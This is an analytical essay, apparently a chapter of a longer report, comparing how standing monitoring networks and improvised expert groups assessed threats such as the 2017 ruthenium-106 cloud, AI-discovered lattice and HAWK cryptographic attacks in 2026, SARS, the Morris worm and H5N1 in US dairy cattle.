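The Ring of Five is an informal group of laboratories that measure traces of radioactivity in the air. Laboratories in Sweden, West Germany, Finland, Norway and Denmark founded it in the mid-1980s, and it has since grown to 22 countries. It has no treaty and no power to demand data. Its members work within national monitoring networks, which European governments began to build in the early 1960s and strengthened after Chernobyl. Governments therefore pay for the instruments, while the Ring keeps the laboratories in contact and in the habit of sharing results.

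The laboratories pump air through filters, usually for a week at a time, and then measure the energies of the gamma rays each filter gives off. These energies differ from one radioactive substance to another. Ruthenium-106 gives off no gamma rays, but it decays into rhodium-106, which does. The laboratories identify ruthenium-106 by rhodium-106's peak at 621.9 kiloelectronvolts and confirm it with two other peaks.

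On Monday 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan alerted the Ring to ruthenium-106 in its air. Most of the laboratories change their filters on Mondays, and colleagues in Austria, the Czech Republic and Norway reported it later that day, at 1 to 10 millibecquerels per cubic metre. A millibecquerel is an average of one radioactive decay every thousand seconds. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser et al., 2019) explains that the laboratories can typically detect a hundredth of a millibecquerel or less. Nobody had found ruthenium-106 in the open atmosphere since Chernobyl, so any reading was a sign of something new.

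Swiss, Austrian and Norwegian authorities issued public notices within about two days. On 8 October, six days after the alert, Germany's Federal Environment Ministry named the southern Urals as the probable source region in *Source of the ruthenium-106 detected in Europe probably located in Southern Urals* (2017), though it said other parts of southern Russia were still possible. The ministry ruled out an accident at a power plant and dated the release to the last week of September. It told Germans they were in no danger, since a week of breathing air with the country's highest reading would give a smaller dose than an hour of natural background radiation. In November, France's IRSN placed the most plausible source between the Urals and the Volga, in Russia or possibly Kazakhstan, according to Dalton's *Ruthenium-106 In Atmosphere Originated In Urals Region, Confirms France's IRSN* (2017).

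About 70 experts contributed to the full analysis, which Masson and colleagues published in July 2019 with more than 1,300 measurements of air and fallout. The team first had to make the readings comparable. The cloud passed most places in one to three days, so clean air diluted the samples on filters that ran for a week. If a cloud of 70 millibecquerels passes in one day, a daily filter records 70 and a weekly one records 10. The team converted every reading to a seven-day average, which in this example is 10 for both filters. Romania's figures had looked the highest in Europe, partly because its stations changed their filters every few hours. After the correction, they were in the same range as those from the Urals to southern central Europe.

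The team then tested other explanations for the cloud.

| Possible source | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Accident at a nuclear reactor | A reactor would have released many radioactive substances, but laboratories found only ruthenium |
| Melted medical source | Sources for treating eyes typically hold less than 10 million becquerels, so a release of 250 trillion would have taken at least 25 million of them |
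| Satellite burning up on re-entry | Air on high mountains held less ruthenium than air in nearby lowlands, and space agencies knew of no missing satellite |
| A site in Romania | Stations across a front of about 600 km detected the cloud together, so it had spread out on the way from a distant source |

More than 30 Romanian stations also recorded the cloud's movement. The eastern ones detected ruthenium on 29 September. The cloud then moved west, and by 1 October the air in the east was clear again. The team used weather records to trace where the air had come from. Air that reached the Danube town of Zimnicea on 30 September, when the station there measured 176 millibecquerels, had crossed Ukraine from Russia. Some of it had passed close to Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the southern Urals, between the evening of 25 September and noon the next day.

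The team also estimated the ruthenium's age from two of its isotopes. The filters at some stations held traces of ruthenium-103, which halves every 39.3 days, while ruthenium-106 halves every 371.8 days. The ratio of the first to the second therefore halves about every 44 days. It had fallen to 0.00027, so the team calculated that the fuel had left its reactor 530 to 590 days before, or 12 to 13 halvings. Plants that reprocess used fuel normally let it cool for much longer, at least four years at La Hague in France. Mayak had an order for an intense radiation source for a physics experiment in Italy. The source would have been easier to make from such fresh fuel, and Mayak cancelled the order shortly after the release.

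These clues agree well with one another but are circumstantial. Only two of the backward paths that the team calculated from Zimnicea, at three-hour intervals, passed very close to Mayak. Most of the highest deposits on the ground lay within 20 km of the complex, but the team warned that people take more samples near nuclear sites than elsewhere. It called Mayak only "a likely candidate". The size of the release was also uncertain. In *Tracing back the elevated Ru-106 measurements in Europe*, Austria's weather service agreed on the region and a date around 25 September, but its estimate of the quantity was four times as high.

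The IAEA worked more slowly and could say less. On 7 October, five days after the Milan alert, it asked its 43 European members for measurements and for any known source. All of them sent data, and none declared an accident. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA confirmed there was no risk to health but would not name a location "without factual reporting from a State". By then its list included only two reports from Russia. Germany had published a probable region using much the same measurements. The IAEA answers to its members, so it has more reason than a national ministry to be careful about implying that one of them has hidden an accident.

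Russian authorities denied responsibility throughout. Officials in two regions of the Urals ruled out a release on 9 October. On 21 November Russia's weather service said it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September, but Mayak immediately denied being the source. A Russian institute invited foreign experts to join an inquiry, which concluded in April 2018 that it had too little data to confirm any explanation. No country had accepted responsibility when *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* appeared in 2020.

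The Ring of Five had the agreed contacts, data channels and methods of a standing network, but no mandate. Its informality helped it share readings on the day of the first alert. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban also detected the ruthenium, as far away as Guadeloupe and Mongolia, but researchers must sign an agreement to see its confidential raw data. The Ring still needed governments to turn its findings into public assessments. Its weekly filters also limited its speed, since about a week passed between the release and the alert.

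The notification treaty might not have required a report in any case. It applies only to releases that could have "radiological safety significance for another State", and a government could have argued that a cloud too thin to harm anyone abroad fell below that threshold. Workers at the site and people living nearby most needed an explanation, but the treaty gives them no right to one.

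## The cryptographers who assessed AI-found attacks

Cryptographers can often examine everything they need, whereas nuclear experts could not inspect the site that released the ruthenium. Designers publish their encryption methods, and an attack is mathematics that any specialist can check if its finder shares it. In November 2026, cryptographers assessed an attack that Anthropic's AI had found on some of the newest encryption standards, and published their judgement the day the attack became public. Two days later, the US government warned of other weaknesses that AI companies had reported to it, but kept the details secret.

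### Secrets in a grid

Encryption on the Internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest methods still in wide use, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and needs shorter keys. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one that large, but spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists. Post-quantum cryptography consists of methods meant to withstand it.

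The leading post-quantum methods hide a secret with small errors. Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5. Its owner publishes 4x + 7y = 48, although the true answer is 47, along with many other equations whose answers are also slightly wrong. If the answers were exact, anyone could find x and y with school algebra. But each step of the algebra combines the errors, and in a problem with hundreds of unknowns they soon become large enough to hide the solution.

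This is also a problem in geometry. The exact answers together mark one point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The published answers mark a spot close to that point. To recover the secret, an attacker must find the nearest grid point, and the work this takes with the best known methods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Shor's method exploits a repeating pattern inside the factoring problem. Nobody has found a pattern that serves the same purpose in lattices generally, or proved that none exists. Confidence in lattices therefore depends on how many capable people have tried to break them and failed.

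In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) distinguishes generic lattices from structured ones, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. The best practical attacks ignore this regularity, so designers have treated the two kinds as equally hard to break. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already support it. ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program.

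### A public contest to break codes

NIST, the US standards agency, chose these methods through a competition opened in 2016. Teams submitted complete designs, and other researchers tried to break them. Some attacks came late, including one that broke the candidate SIKE in an hour on a laptop after it had survived for years. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 and has been running another contest, for additional signature methods, since 2022.

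The competition gave cryptographers a common way to judge an attack. Each team states how much work it would take to break each version of its design, usually in bits, where 100 bits means about 2¹⁰⁰ operations. A new attack matters if it lowers that number. Le, Bros and colleagues (February 2026) told the contest's public mailing list, in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, that they could reduce the work needed to break one version of a candidate called SNOVA from 310 bits to 181.

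People also use the mailing list to argue with NIST. In the thread *Classic McEliece* (2025), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked the agency to correct a report, and NIST's Dustin Moody answered him publicly. Moody added that SUPERCOP, a shared collection of speed measurements, had been very useful to the agency for years.

By 2026, these cryptographers had most of what a standing network needs: agreed contacts, an open data channel, common methods and a baseline of published security estimates. NIST had a mandate to choose standards, but it could not require anyone outside the agency to review an attack. Universities and companies paid most of the reviewers, who also had a professional incentive, because breaking a well-known design builds a cryptographer's reputation.

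### Eight days in April 2024

On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a preprint, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claiming that a quantum computer could efficiently solve some versions of the equations-with-errors problem. These did not include the versions used in NIST's chosen standards, but an improved attack might have worked on those too. Specialists in several countries began reading the preprint at once. On 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step of the algorithm. Chen said the same day that he did not know how to fix it.

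The preprint was public and the people able to follow it were already watching the same archive, so nobody had to convene them. Chen's admission settled the matter without a ruling from any official body.

More papers raised similar alarms in 2026. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* reports that two outside experts had confirmed fatal flaws in one of them by 25 May. Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer, pointed out that the attack on ML-KEM searched for an object that did not depend on the secret key, so finding it could not reveal the key. Keyfactor, a security company, says another claimed quantum attack on the standards stood for about two weeks before Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that it could not work.

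The claims in all these cases were wrong, and a wrong claim is quicker to assess because a reader can stop at the first fatal error. Confirming an attack requires checking every step.

### HAWK

In July 2026, reviewers had to check an attack on HAWK that turned out to be correct. HAWK was a lattice-based signature method, valued for its short signatures, and one of nine candidates left in NIST's newer contest. It had survived two years of expert review. In *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could search for the secret key in a lattice with at most half as many dimensions, but they did not have such a symmetry.

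Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one of these attacks. The company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the whole effort took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The employee who supervised the model was not an expert in lattices and mostly gave it advice on managing the project. The Hacker News reported how the attack affected the estimated computation needed to recover a key.

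| Version | Purpose | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for attackers | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for use | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The figures for the two larger versions count elementary logic operations, so they are not exactly comparable with the first row. The attack on HAWK-512 needs about four trillion times fewer operations than before, but it is still far beyond any computer. For HAWK-256, Anthropic's program recovers a key in under four hours on one large server, then signs a message with it and checks the signature using NIST's reference software. A sceptic could therefore test the attack without following the mathematics in Straznickas and Weis (2026), *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*.

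Anthropic posted the result to NIST's mailing list on 28 July, and the HAWK team withdrew its design the next day. The team confirmed the attack and concluded that the obvious remedies, such as doubling the key size, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Qtonic Quantum (2026), which sells cryptographic audits, reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the attack within about five hours and that the team withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post. The Hacker News confirms the withdrawal date but found no replies in the thread when it first looked, so Qtonic Quantum is the only source for the five-hour figure.

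Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, so the people best able to judge it had already had weeks to do so privately. The 17 hours therefore do not measure how long the assessment took.

An attack that nobody can run takes much longer to confirm. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The model found the improvement in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not specialists in the field, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Qtonic Quantum reports that participants in the HAWK thread were already asking for AI-found attacks to come with computer-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on small targets. One participant feared that there would soon be more claims than people could agree on. The thread also contained a weaker attack on HAWK that another researcher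 had produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and written up on 17 July, so Anthropic was not the only source of such claims.

### Two weeks of rumours

On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers and the US government drafts of four papers on lattices, which an unreleased Claude model had produced. While the reviewers were assessing them, people on social media falsely claimed that someone had broken RSA, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major discoveries. On 28 November the Guardian covered the rumours, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase told customers that it had seen no specific information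 about a practical threat.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) became public on Sunday. Its website listed 21 members, offered advice on disclosing and recovering from broken encryption, and described its first statement only as "forthcoming". Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee and co-author of the HAWK paper, announced the group on X. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Weis then had to explain that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant to hint at anything. Anthropic did not answer Otto's questions.

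The timing made it very hard to calm people down, because readers learned that 21 eminent cryptographers had organised themselves to deal with broken encryption, but not what they were reviewing. The members could not easily have explained while the papers were unpublished. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But people who wait also need something to tell the public if word gets out early, even if only which systems are not in question. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi did a little of this on his own initiative when he posted that he had seen a "very significant" result that did not concern RSA.

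### What the group concluded

Anthropic published the papers on Monday 30 November, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day. The most important paper describes a quantum attack on structured lattices that needs computation that grows much more slowly with problem size than earlier attacks did. CIRG judged that the attack does not currently threaten ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because against them it needs far more computation than previously known attacks, which are already too slow to be practical.

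An attack can be an important advance and still be useless in practice, because its growth rate is a poor guide to how many operations it needs at a particular size. The new attack is quasi-polynomial. A simple quasi-polynomial attack takes n^(log₂ n) operations on a problem of size n. When n doubles from 256 to 512, that number rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while an attack that takes 2ⁿ operations goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². For large enough problems, the quasi-polynomial attack is always faster. In Anthropic's formula, however, a further factor multiplies the exponent, and that factor increases with the number of blocks in the lattice. Stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA have more blocks, but each block stays at size 256. The attack gains its advantage only as the blocks grow, so choosing a stronger version of either standard does not bring users into the range where the attack excels.

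The group's members used AI models to help them improve the attack as far as they could and then estimate how many operations it would need. Even with assumptions that favoured the attacker, they found that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. They gave only a lower bound and did not publish the calculation with their statement, but the margin is so wide that the bound could be wrong by a factor of many billions without changing the conclusion.

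The group was much less sure about the future. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon but left open whether the improvements would make the real standards easier to break. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, since a quantum computer would break the older methods far more easily. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a method quickly. The group pressed NIST to standardise more alternatives. NIST had already chosen a backup, HQC, that does not use lattices, as Otto (2026) notes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

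The other three papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, and Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack on the main systems that use them. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence of the systems' security. But unlike a proof, which anyone can check, a failed search is only as convincing as the effort behind it. The group therefore asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had withstood the attacks and how much work they had put in.

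Other experts soon reached compatible conclusions. On 1 December Ryan, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, advised organisations already using the standards to change nothing for now. He expected that sorting out the wider implications would take weeks or months. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

### New group, old colleagues

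CIRG had been public for one day when it issued its judgement. It had no official mandate, and its members served in a personal capacity. It did not explain on its website how it chose incidents or published findings. By the definitions used for the other networks, it was closer to an ad hoc group than to a standing one.

Its members already knew the problem well. In a 2010 paper with Oded Regev, two of them, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert, had introduced one of the structured problems that Anthropic's model attacked. Lyubashevsky also helped to design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Peikert also had some experience judging AI-written mathematics. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, he said he had been astonished by an earlier OpenAI proof about the nearest-point problem in lattices. The group could form quickly because its members had spent years in the same field, and the contest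 had already given them fixed targets and a common measure of the computing resources an attack needs. The SARS laboratories of 2003 were also newly organised but built on old working relationships.

The close ties could also bias the assessment, as they could on WHO's variant panel. Someone who designed a standard has a reason to find it sound, and Anthropic chose which cryptographers saw the drafts first. Neither seems to have softened the assessment much, since the group told readers to expect better attacks and to rely less on the kind of lattice that several of its members had built their careers studying.

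Anthropic did much to speed up the assessment by sharing its drafts before publication. The statement came 14 days after the company shared them, and NIST's came 17 days after the government received them. If Anthropic had published without warning, the specialists would have had to do the same work in public. The response to Chen's preprint suggests that they might not have been slower, though his paper contained an error for them to find.

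### Weaknesses that outsiders cannot check

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged those who run the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which cites discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". British officials confirmed the next day that such a discovery existed. The rumours had been wrong about the lattice papers, but AI companies did have findings about encryption in current use.

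Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few more details on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the Internet, and had reported them to the US government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the vulnerable systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

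They have a strong reason to keep the attack secret. A software maker can usually release a fix along with the warning, but a flaw in the mathematics may require the whole Internet to change methods, which takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own systems until the first half of 2027, even though they have moved up work once planned for several years out. Publishing the attack now would give it to criminals and foreign intelligence services well before most organisations could protect themselves.

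Outsiders can only guess at the details. Matthew Prince, who runs the Internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, but that RSA might still work as a stopgap. He also suspected that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the announcement mentioned no major advance in quantum hardware. Both men recommend moving to post-quantum methods quickly. But a bank with thousands of systems cannot replace them all at once, and it would need to know which of the two is right about RSA to decide where to start.

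It is hard for outsiders to judge the severity of the danger from official descriptions. The NSA wrote of "a significant threat", while EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes a separate joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, but neither gives the number of operations an attack would take, which is the first thing CIRG's readers learned about the lattice result.

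Cryptographers have some experience of judging claims they cannot check. In April 2026, when Google withheld details of an improved quantum attack on elliptic-curve signatures, a participant in the NIST mailing-list thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* wrote that he usually doubted such claims. He took this one more seriously because he respected the people behind it and because Google had brought forward its own plans to change its encryption. There is similar evidence now. Anthropic and OpenAI are paying to replace their systems early, and six other large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined them in urging everyone else to hurry. Companies seldom take on such costs for a threat they think imaginary, so they appear to believe the findings, but they may have overestimated them. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI described close consultation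 with the government about disclosure but no review by outside cryptographers.

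## Whether a standing network is a precondition for speed

The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers published their judgement one day after their group became public. This might suggest that a permanent organisation is unnecessary, but it could equally show the value of preparation, since the members had studied the same problems for years. Comparing this case with the earlier ones helps separate what a permanent organisation adds from what its people, methods and evidence would have achieved without it.

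### The cases side by side

The last column counts days from the first clear alert unless the cell gives another starting point.

| Case | Age when tested | Who saw the signal | Who held the evidence | Who had the mandate | Who paid | Days to first assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | No network | Staff at infected sites | Anyone with an infected machine | Nobody | Mostly universities | Under 1 for the first repair |
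| SARS, 2003 | New group; influenza network, 51 years | Hospital doctors | Hospitals and laboratories; China for the earliest cases | WHO | Existing laboratories | 35 from WHO's alert to a confirmed cause |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA centre, 6 years | Plant operators | Plant operators | Japan's government | Governments | Under 1 for the first evacuation order |
| Ruthenium cloud, 2017 | Ring of Five, about 30 years | A laboratory in Milan | Laboratories had the readings; no state reported the source | National governments | Governments | 2 for public notices, 6 for a probable source |
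| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO's long-standing reporting system | Hospitals in Wuhan | Chinese authorities | WHO | WHO's members and donors | 20 to confirmed spread between people, 30 to an international emergency |
| Omicron, 2021 | South African network, 18 months; WHO panel, 17 months | Laboratory technicians in Pretoria | Laboratories in South Africa and Botswana | WHO | Research grants, HIV programmes and the experts' employers | 11 |
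| Log4Shell, 2021 | CVE catalogue, 22 years | An engineer at Alibaba | Anyone who downloaded the code | Apache for the software, CISA for US agencies | Volunteers, companies and the US government | 16 from the private report, 1 from exposure |
| Chen's preprint, 2024 | No group | Readers of the preprint | Everyone | Nobody | Mostly the readers' employers | 8 |
| Lattice papers, 2026 | Review group, 1 day; NIST's contest, 10 years | Anthropic | Anthropic, then the reviewers it chose | NIST, for standards only | Universities and companies | 14 from the private drafts, same day as publication |

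These times are not directly comparable. WHO's SARS alert had already given hospitals something to act on, so the 35 days measure how long it took to prove the cause. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Finding a single error was enough to invalidate Chen's preprint, but the SARS laboratories had to find an unknown virus and then show that it made people ill.

Even so, older networks were not consistently faster. A mandate did not guarantee speed either, since WHO had one in both 2020 and 2021. In at least four of the nine cases, the people who identified the threat had no authority to issue an official judgement.

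### Groups formed during the event

The Morris worm is the clearest counterexample to the strong claim that fast assessment is impossible without a standing network. According to *With Microscope and Tweezers*, within 39 hours of the first reports, analysts knew enough to judge the worm harmless to data, and MIT was presenting its findings to about ten television crews and 25 reporters.

MIT had no mandate, and Berkeley's authority came only from distributing the software, but system managers acted on Berkeley's repairs, and the repairs worked. Someone who insists on an official judgement could still say that no first assessment took place. The lack of an official source delayed the managers and caused confusion, but it did not stop the analysts from finding the answer.

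The SARS laboratories are weaker evidence against the claim, because WHO convened them. WHO also activated an existing body, the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, to find volunteers for the worst-hit countries (LeDuc and Barry, 2004, *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century*). Laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and Atlanta isolated the new coronavirus almost simultaneously, so any one of them could probably have found it without the group. The group was more useful for confirmation. WHO's *SARS virus identified* describes weeks when much of the evidence pointed to the virus but none was conclusive.

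The 2026 cryptographers are also an ambiguous case. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, regards their group as an addition to existing arrangements, including NIST's standards process and established ways of disclosing flaws. On that view, the group was the newest part of a standing network. Chen's preprint is a better test because nobody convened the specialists who found its error.

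A standing network is therefore not a precondition for speed, at least for threats that any competent person can examine. The worm was on thousands of machines, and Chen's argument was on a public website. None of the cases shows an improvised group quickly assessing a threat when the only party with the evidence refused to share it.

### What the improvised groups already had

A defender of standing networks can reply that these groups were less improvised than they looked. Sociologists at the Disaster Research Center have a useful way to test this: they sort responding groups by whether their tasks and their structure are new. *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, by Dynes and Quarantelli of the center, then at Ohio State University, examines how communities organise their response to disasters and where typical disaster plans are weak.

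A fire brigade putting out fires is an *established* group. A relief charity that takes on hundreds of volunteers to do its usual work is *expanding*, and a building firm that sends its crews to dig for survivors is *extending*. Neighbours who form a search party are *emergent*, because both the task and the group are new.

By these criteria, few of the improvised groups were fully emergent. Almost everyone on the MIT team belonged to the Student Information Processing Board, a volunteer student organisation that wrote software and gave computing advice. It already had members, an office and habits of working together, so it was an extending group. The SARS laboratories and the cryptographers did familiar work within a new structure. Spafford's mailing list was the closest to an emergent group, and it started more than a day after the worm.

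This suggests that experts improvise quickly when either the task or the group is familiar. Three cases can't establish that rule, but it is more precise than saying that every successful group had a hidden network. The rule would be false if strangers with no common training assessed an unfamiliar threat within days. The table contains no such case, but nobody looked for one when choosing the cases.

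The worm analysts attributed much of their success to personal contacts. According to *With Microscope and Tweezers*, people called and emailed those "they knew and trusted", which worked well but which nobody could formalise. It adds that such contacts had limits, since someone who needed the manager of Ohio State's network at three in the morning might not know whom to call.

Trust can also form between strangers. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) argues that members of a temporary group must decide at once whether to trust one another. With no shared history, they judge one another largely by role. For example, a patient lets an anaesthetist she has never met put her to sleep because the hospital has given that person the job.

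A telephone call during the worm outbreak shows how this works. The MIT team called Berkeley at 5:45 on Friday morning to exchange code, and the person who answered suspected that the callers might be the attacker. They gave him an MIT number that he could look up in the Internet's public directory. He never called back, apparently satisfied that the number could be checked, and the teams exchanged their code.

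Swift trust depends less on long friendships than on recognised roles, which somebody must maintain between emergencies. A public directory, a list of reference laboratories and a reputation for sound published work all let strangers judge one another quickly. Meyerson and colleagues drew on earlier research and secondary sources, so they explain how temporary groups can work but not how often such groups reach the right answer.

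### Networks that existed and were slow

A standing network is not sufficient for speed either. Some delays occurred because the network lacked evidence, as WHO did in January 2020 and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it misjudged Fukushima. More staff or exercises would have done little in either case.

In other cases officials had evidence but were slow to act on it. Japan had no threshold for moving people off contaminated land, WHO took weeks to raise Delta to its top category, and the IAEA would not name a source for the ruthenium cloud.

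The ruthenium case is some evidence against even the weak claim that standing networks make speed more likely. The IAEA held back because it depends on its members, while a German ministry was able to speak. An official network can therefore delay an answer that its own experts could give.

SARS also showed that a network can only work on what reaches it. WHO received a report late, which *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* attributes to a lack of field investigators, laboratory testing and openness in southern China. The alarm that did reach WHO depended heavily on one alert doctor in Hanoi. According to *Molecular mechanisms of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)*, he was Carlo Urbani, a WHO scientist who later died of the disease.

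### Bird flu in American dairy cattle

The United States already had most of a standing network when H5N1 bird flu reached its dairy herds. Federal veterinary laboratories could sequence the virus, and a national group of animal health laboratories could test samples. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and WHO each had a tool for scoring an influenza virus's pandemic risk. Nextstrain, the website that draws viral family trees, was already analysing H5N1 genomes and quickly added the cattle outbreak, as *Nextstrain automates real-time phylogenetic analysis of open data* describes.

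The network had no baseline for influenza in cattle. Influenza A viruses were not known to circulate in them, so American surveillance of farm animals concentrated on pigs and poultry. Lowen, Baker and colleagues (2025) report in *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* that the outbreak was recognized in March 2024. Genetic analysis suggests that the virus had passed from birds to cattle in late 2023 or early 2024, so it may have spread for months before anyone noticed.

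On Sunday 21 April, about a month into the known outbreak, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uploaded 239 genetic sequences from cattle, birds and other animals. The department's announcement, reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *USDA Publishes H5N1 Influenza A Virus Genetic Sequences on publicly available site* (2024), presented the upload as rapid sharing. Scientists in the US and abroad had been pressing for the data. *USDA releases H5N1 bird flu genetic data eagerly awaited by scientists* (Branswell, 2024) reports that their excitement soon turned to frustration because the files did not show when or where the samples were collected.

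Without dates and places, researchers can see that two viruses are related but struggle to work out how the infection moved between farms. One scientist told Scientific American that the gaps were "very abnormal". Florence Débarre, an evolutionary biologist in Paris, searched online for the missing details, and her colleagues recovered dates and locations for 152 of the 239 samples. Outside scientists also used the incomplete data to infer that the virus might have circulated undetected for months, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find clues in early analysis*.

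The sequences were slow to arrive in usable form. USDA scientists posted raw machine readings in one public database, then posted the finished genomes in another an average of 41 days later. A laboratory at Scripps Research, a private institute in California, wrote software to assemble the genomes from the raw readings and published the results, which Nextstrain began using. Outsiders working through an improvised arrangement made up for some of a standing network's delay.

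The delays were partly deliberate. Lowen and colleagues explain that USDA analysed the genomes in real time and quickly gave the results to state animal health officials, who managed the response. USDA could not publish a sample's state and date until that state had finished its investigation. These officials therefore knew more than the public record suggests, and the restrictions mainly affected independent scientists, who might have seen patterns across states. The criticism comes from influenza researchers who want more funding for their field, but one of them worked for USDA.

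*Dairy Sites with Milk Exposure* reports that many farmers were reluctant to join investigations because they feared the regulatory and economic consequences of an infection. Its samples came from farms that volunteered, and a federal team went to Michigan at the invitation of the state's agriculture department. Federal investigators thus faced a milder version, within one country, of the problem that WHO and the IAEA have with governments.

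Milk from shops gave a better idea of the outbreak's scale. Researchers found genetic traces of influenza A in 36% of samples tested between 13 April and 3 May, when officials had reported infection in fewer than 0.1% of herds (*Retail Milk Monitoring of Influenza A(H5N1) in Dairy Cattle, United States, 2024–2025*). The figures are not directly comparable, because dairies mix milk from many farms, so one infected herd can affect many cartons. But the difference was large enough to show that the official count was missing many infections.

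A federal order in April required testing before dairy cattle crossed state lines, but some states still collected no samples on farms while others searched systematically. By December officials had confirmed the virus in herds in 16 states and counted 61 human infections linked to the outbreak. A survey of 115 dairy workers in Michigan and Colorado found signs of past infection in 7%, half of whom did not remember being ill. The network could identify the virus but could not measure its spread, and Lowen and colleagues still listed the size of the outbreak among the basic unknowns.

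### How the choice of cases affects the comparison

Most of the cases are in the table because somebody assessed a threat quickly enough for others to write about it. This can make standing networks look more useful than they are. Suppose networks handled 40 threats and ad hoc groups handled ten, and each kind of group was fast in one case out of five. A historian who collected only the fast assessments would find that networks made eight of the ten, even though they were no more likely than ad hoc groups to be fast.

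There is also a bias in the other direction, toward ad hoc groups. When an official network fails, a parliament or an independent panel may investigate, and its report survives. If five academics exchange emails about a strange virus and get nowhere, they probably leave no record. The ad hoc groups that people remember are therefore likely to be better than average.

Good laboratories, rather than networks, may also explain the speed. The H5N1 outbreak is slight evidence against this, because the United States had excellent laboratories and still struggled to share data. South Africa had much less money but published its first Omicron genomes four days after sequencing them. Good laboratories are evidently not enough, but South Africa's were good too, and none of the cases shows what a well-organised network can do with poor ones.

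A fairer sample would start from lists of threats that officials compiled without knowing how the assessments would turn out. Researchers could take every variant that WHO placed under monitoring, every flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, or all 219 radiation events that the IAEA learned of in 2012. They would then have to include false alarms, slow cases and threats that nobody assessed. *Group Emergence in Community Crises* (1969), a small precedent, compared three community emergencies in which new groups formed with two in which none did, to find out which conditions helped groups form.

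For each threat, the researchers would record two starting times, the earliest sign in stored samples or computer logs and the first alert. If they timed only from the alert, a network that notices problems late could look quick. They would also check whether the first assessment held up, so that reckless guesses did not count as successes. To separate the effect of networks from that of wealth, they could compare countries with similar laboratories, or one country before and after it set up a network.

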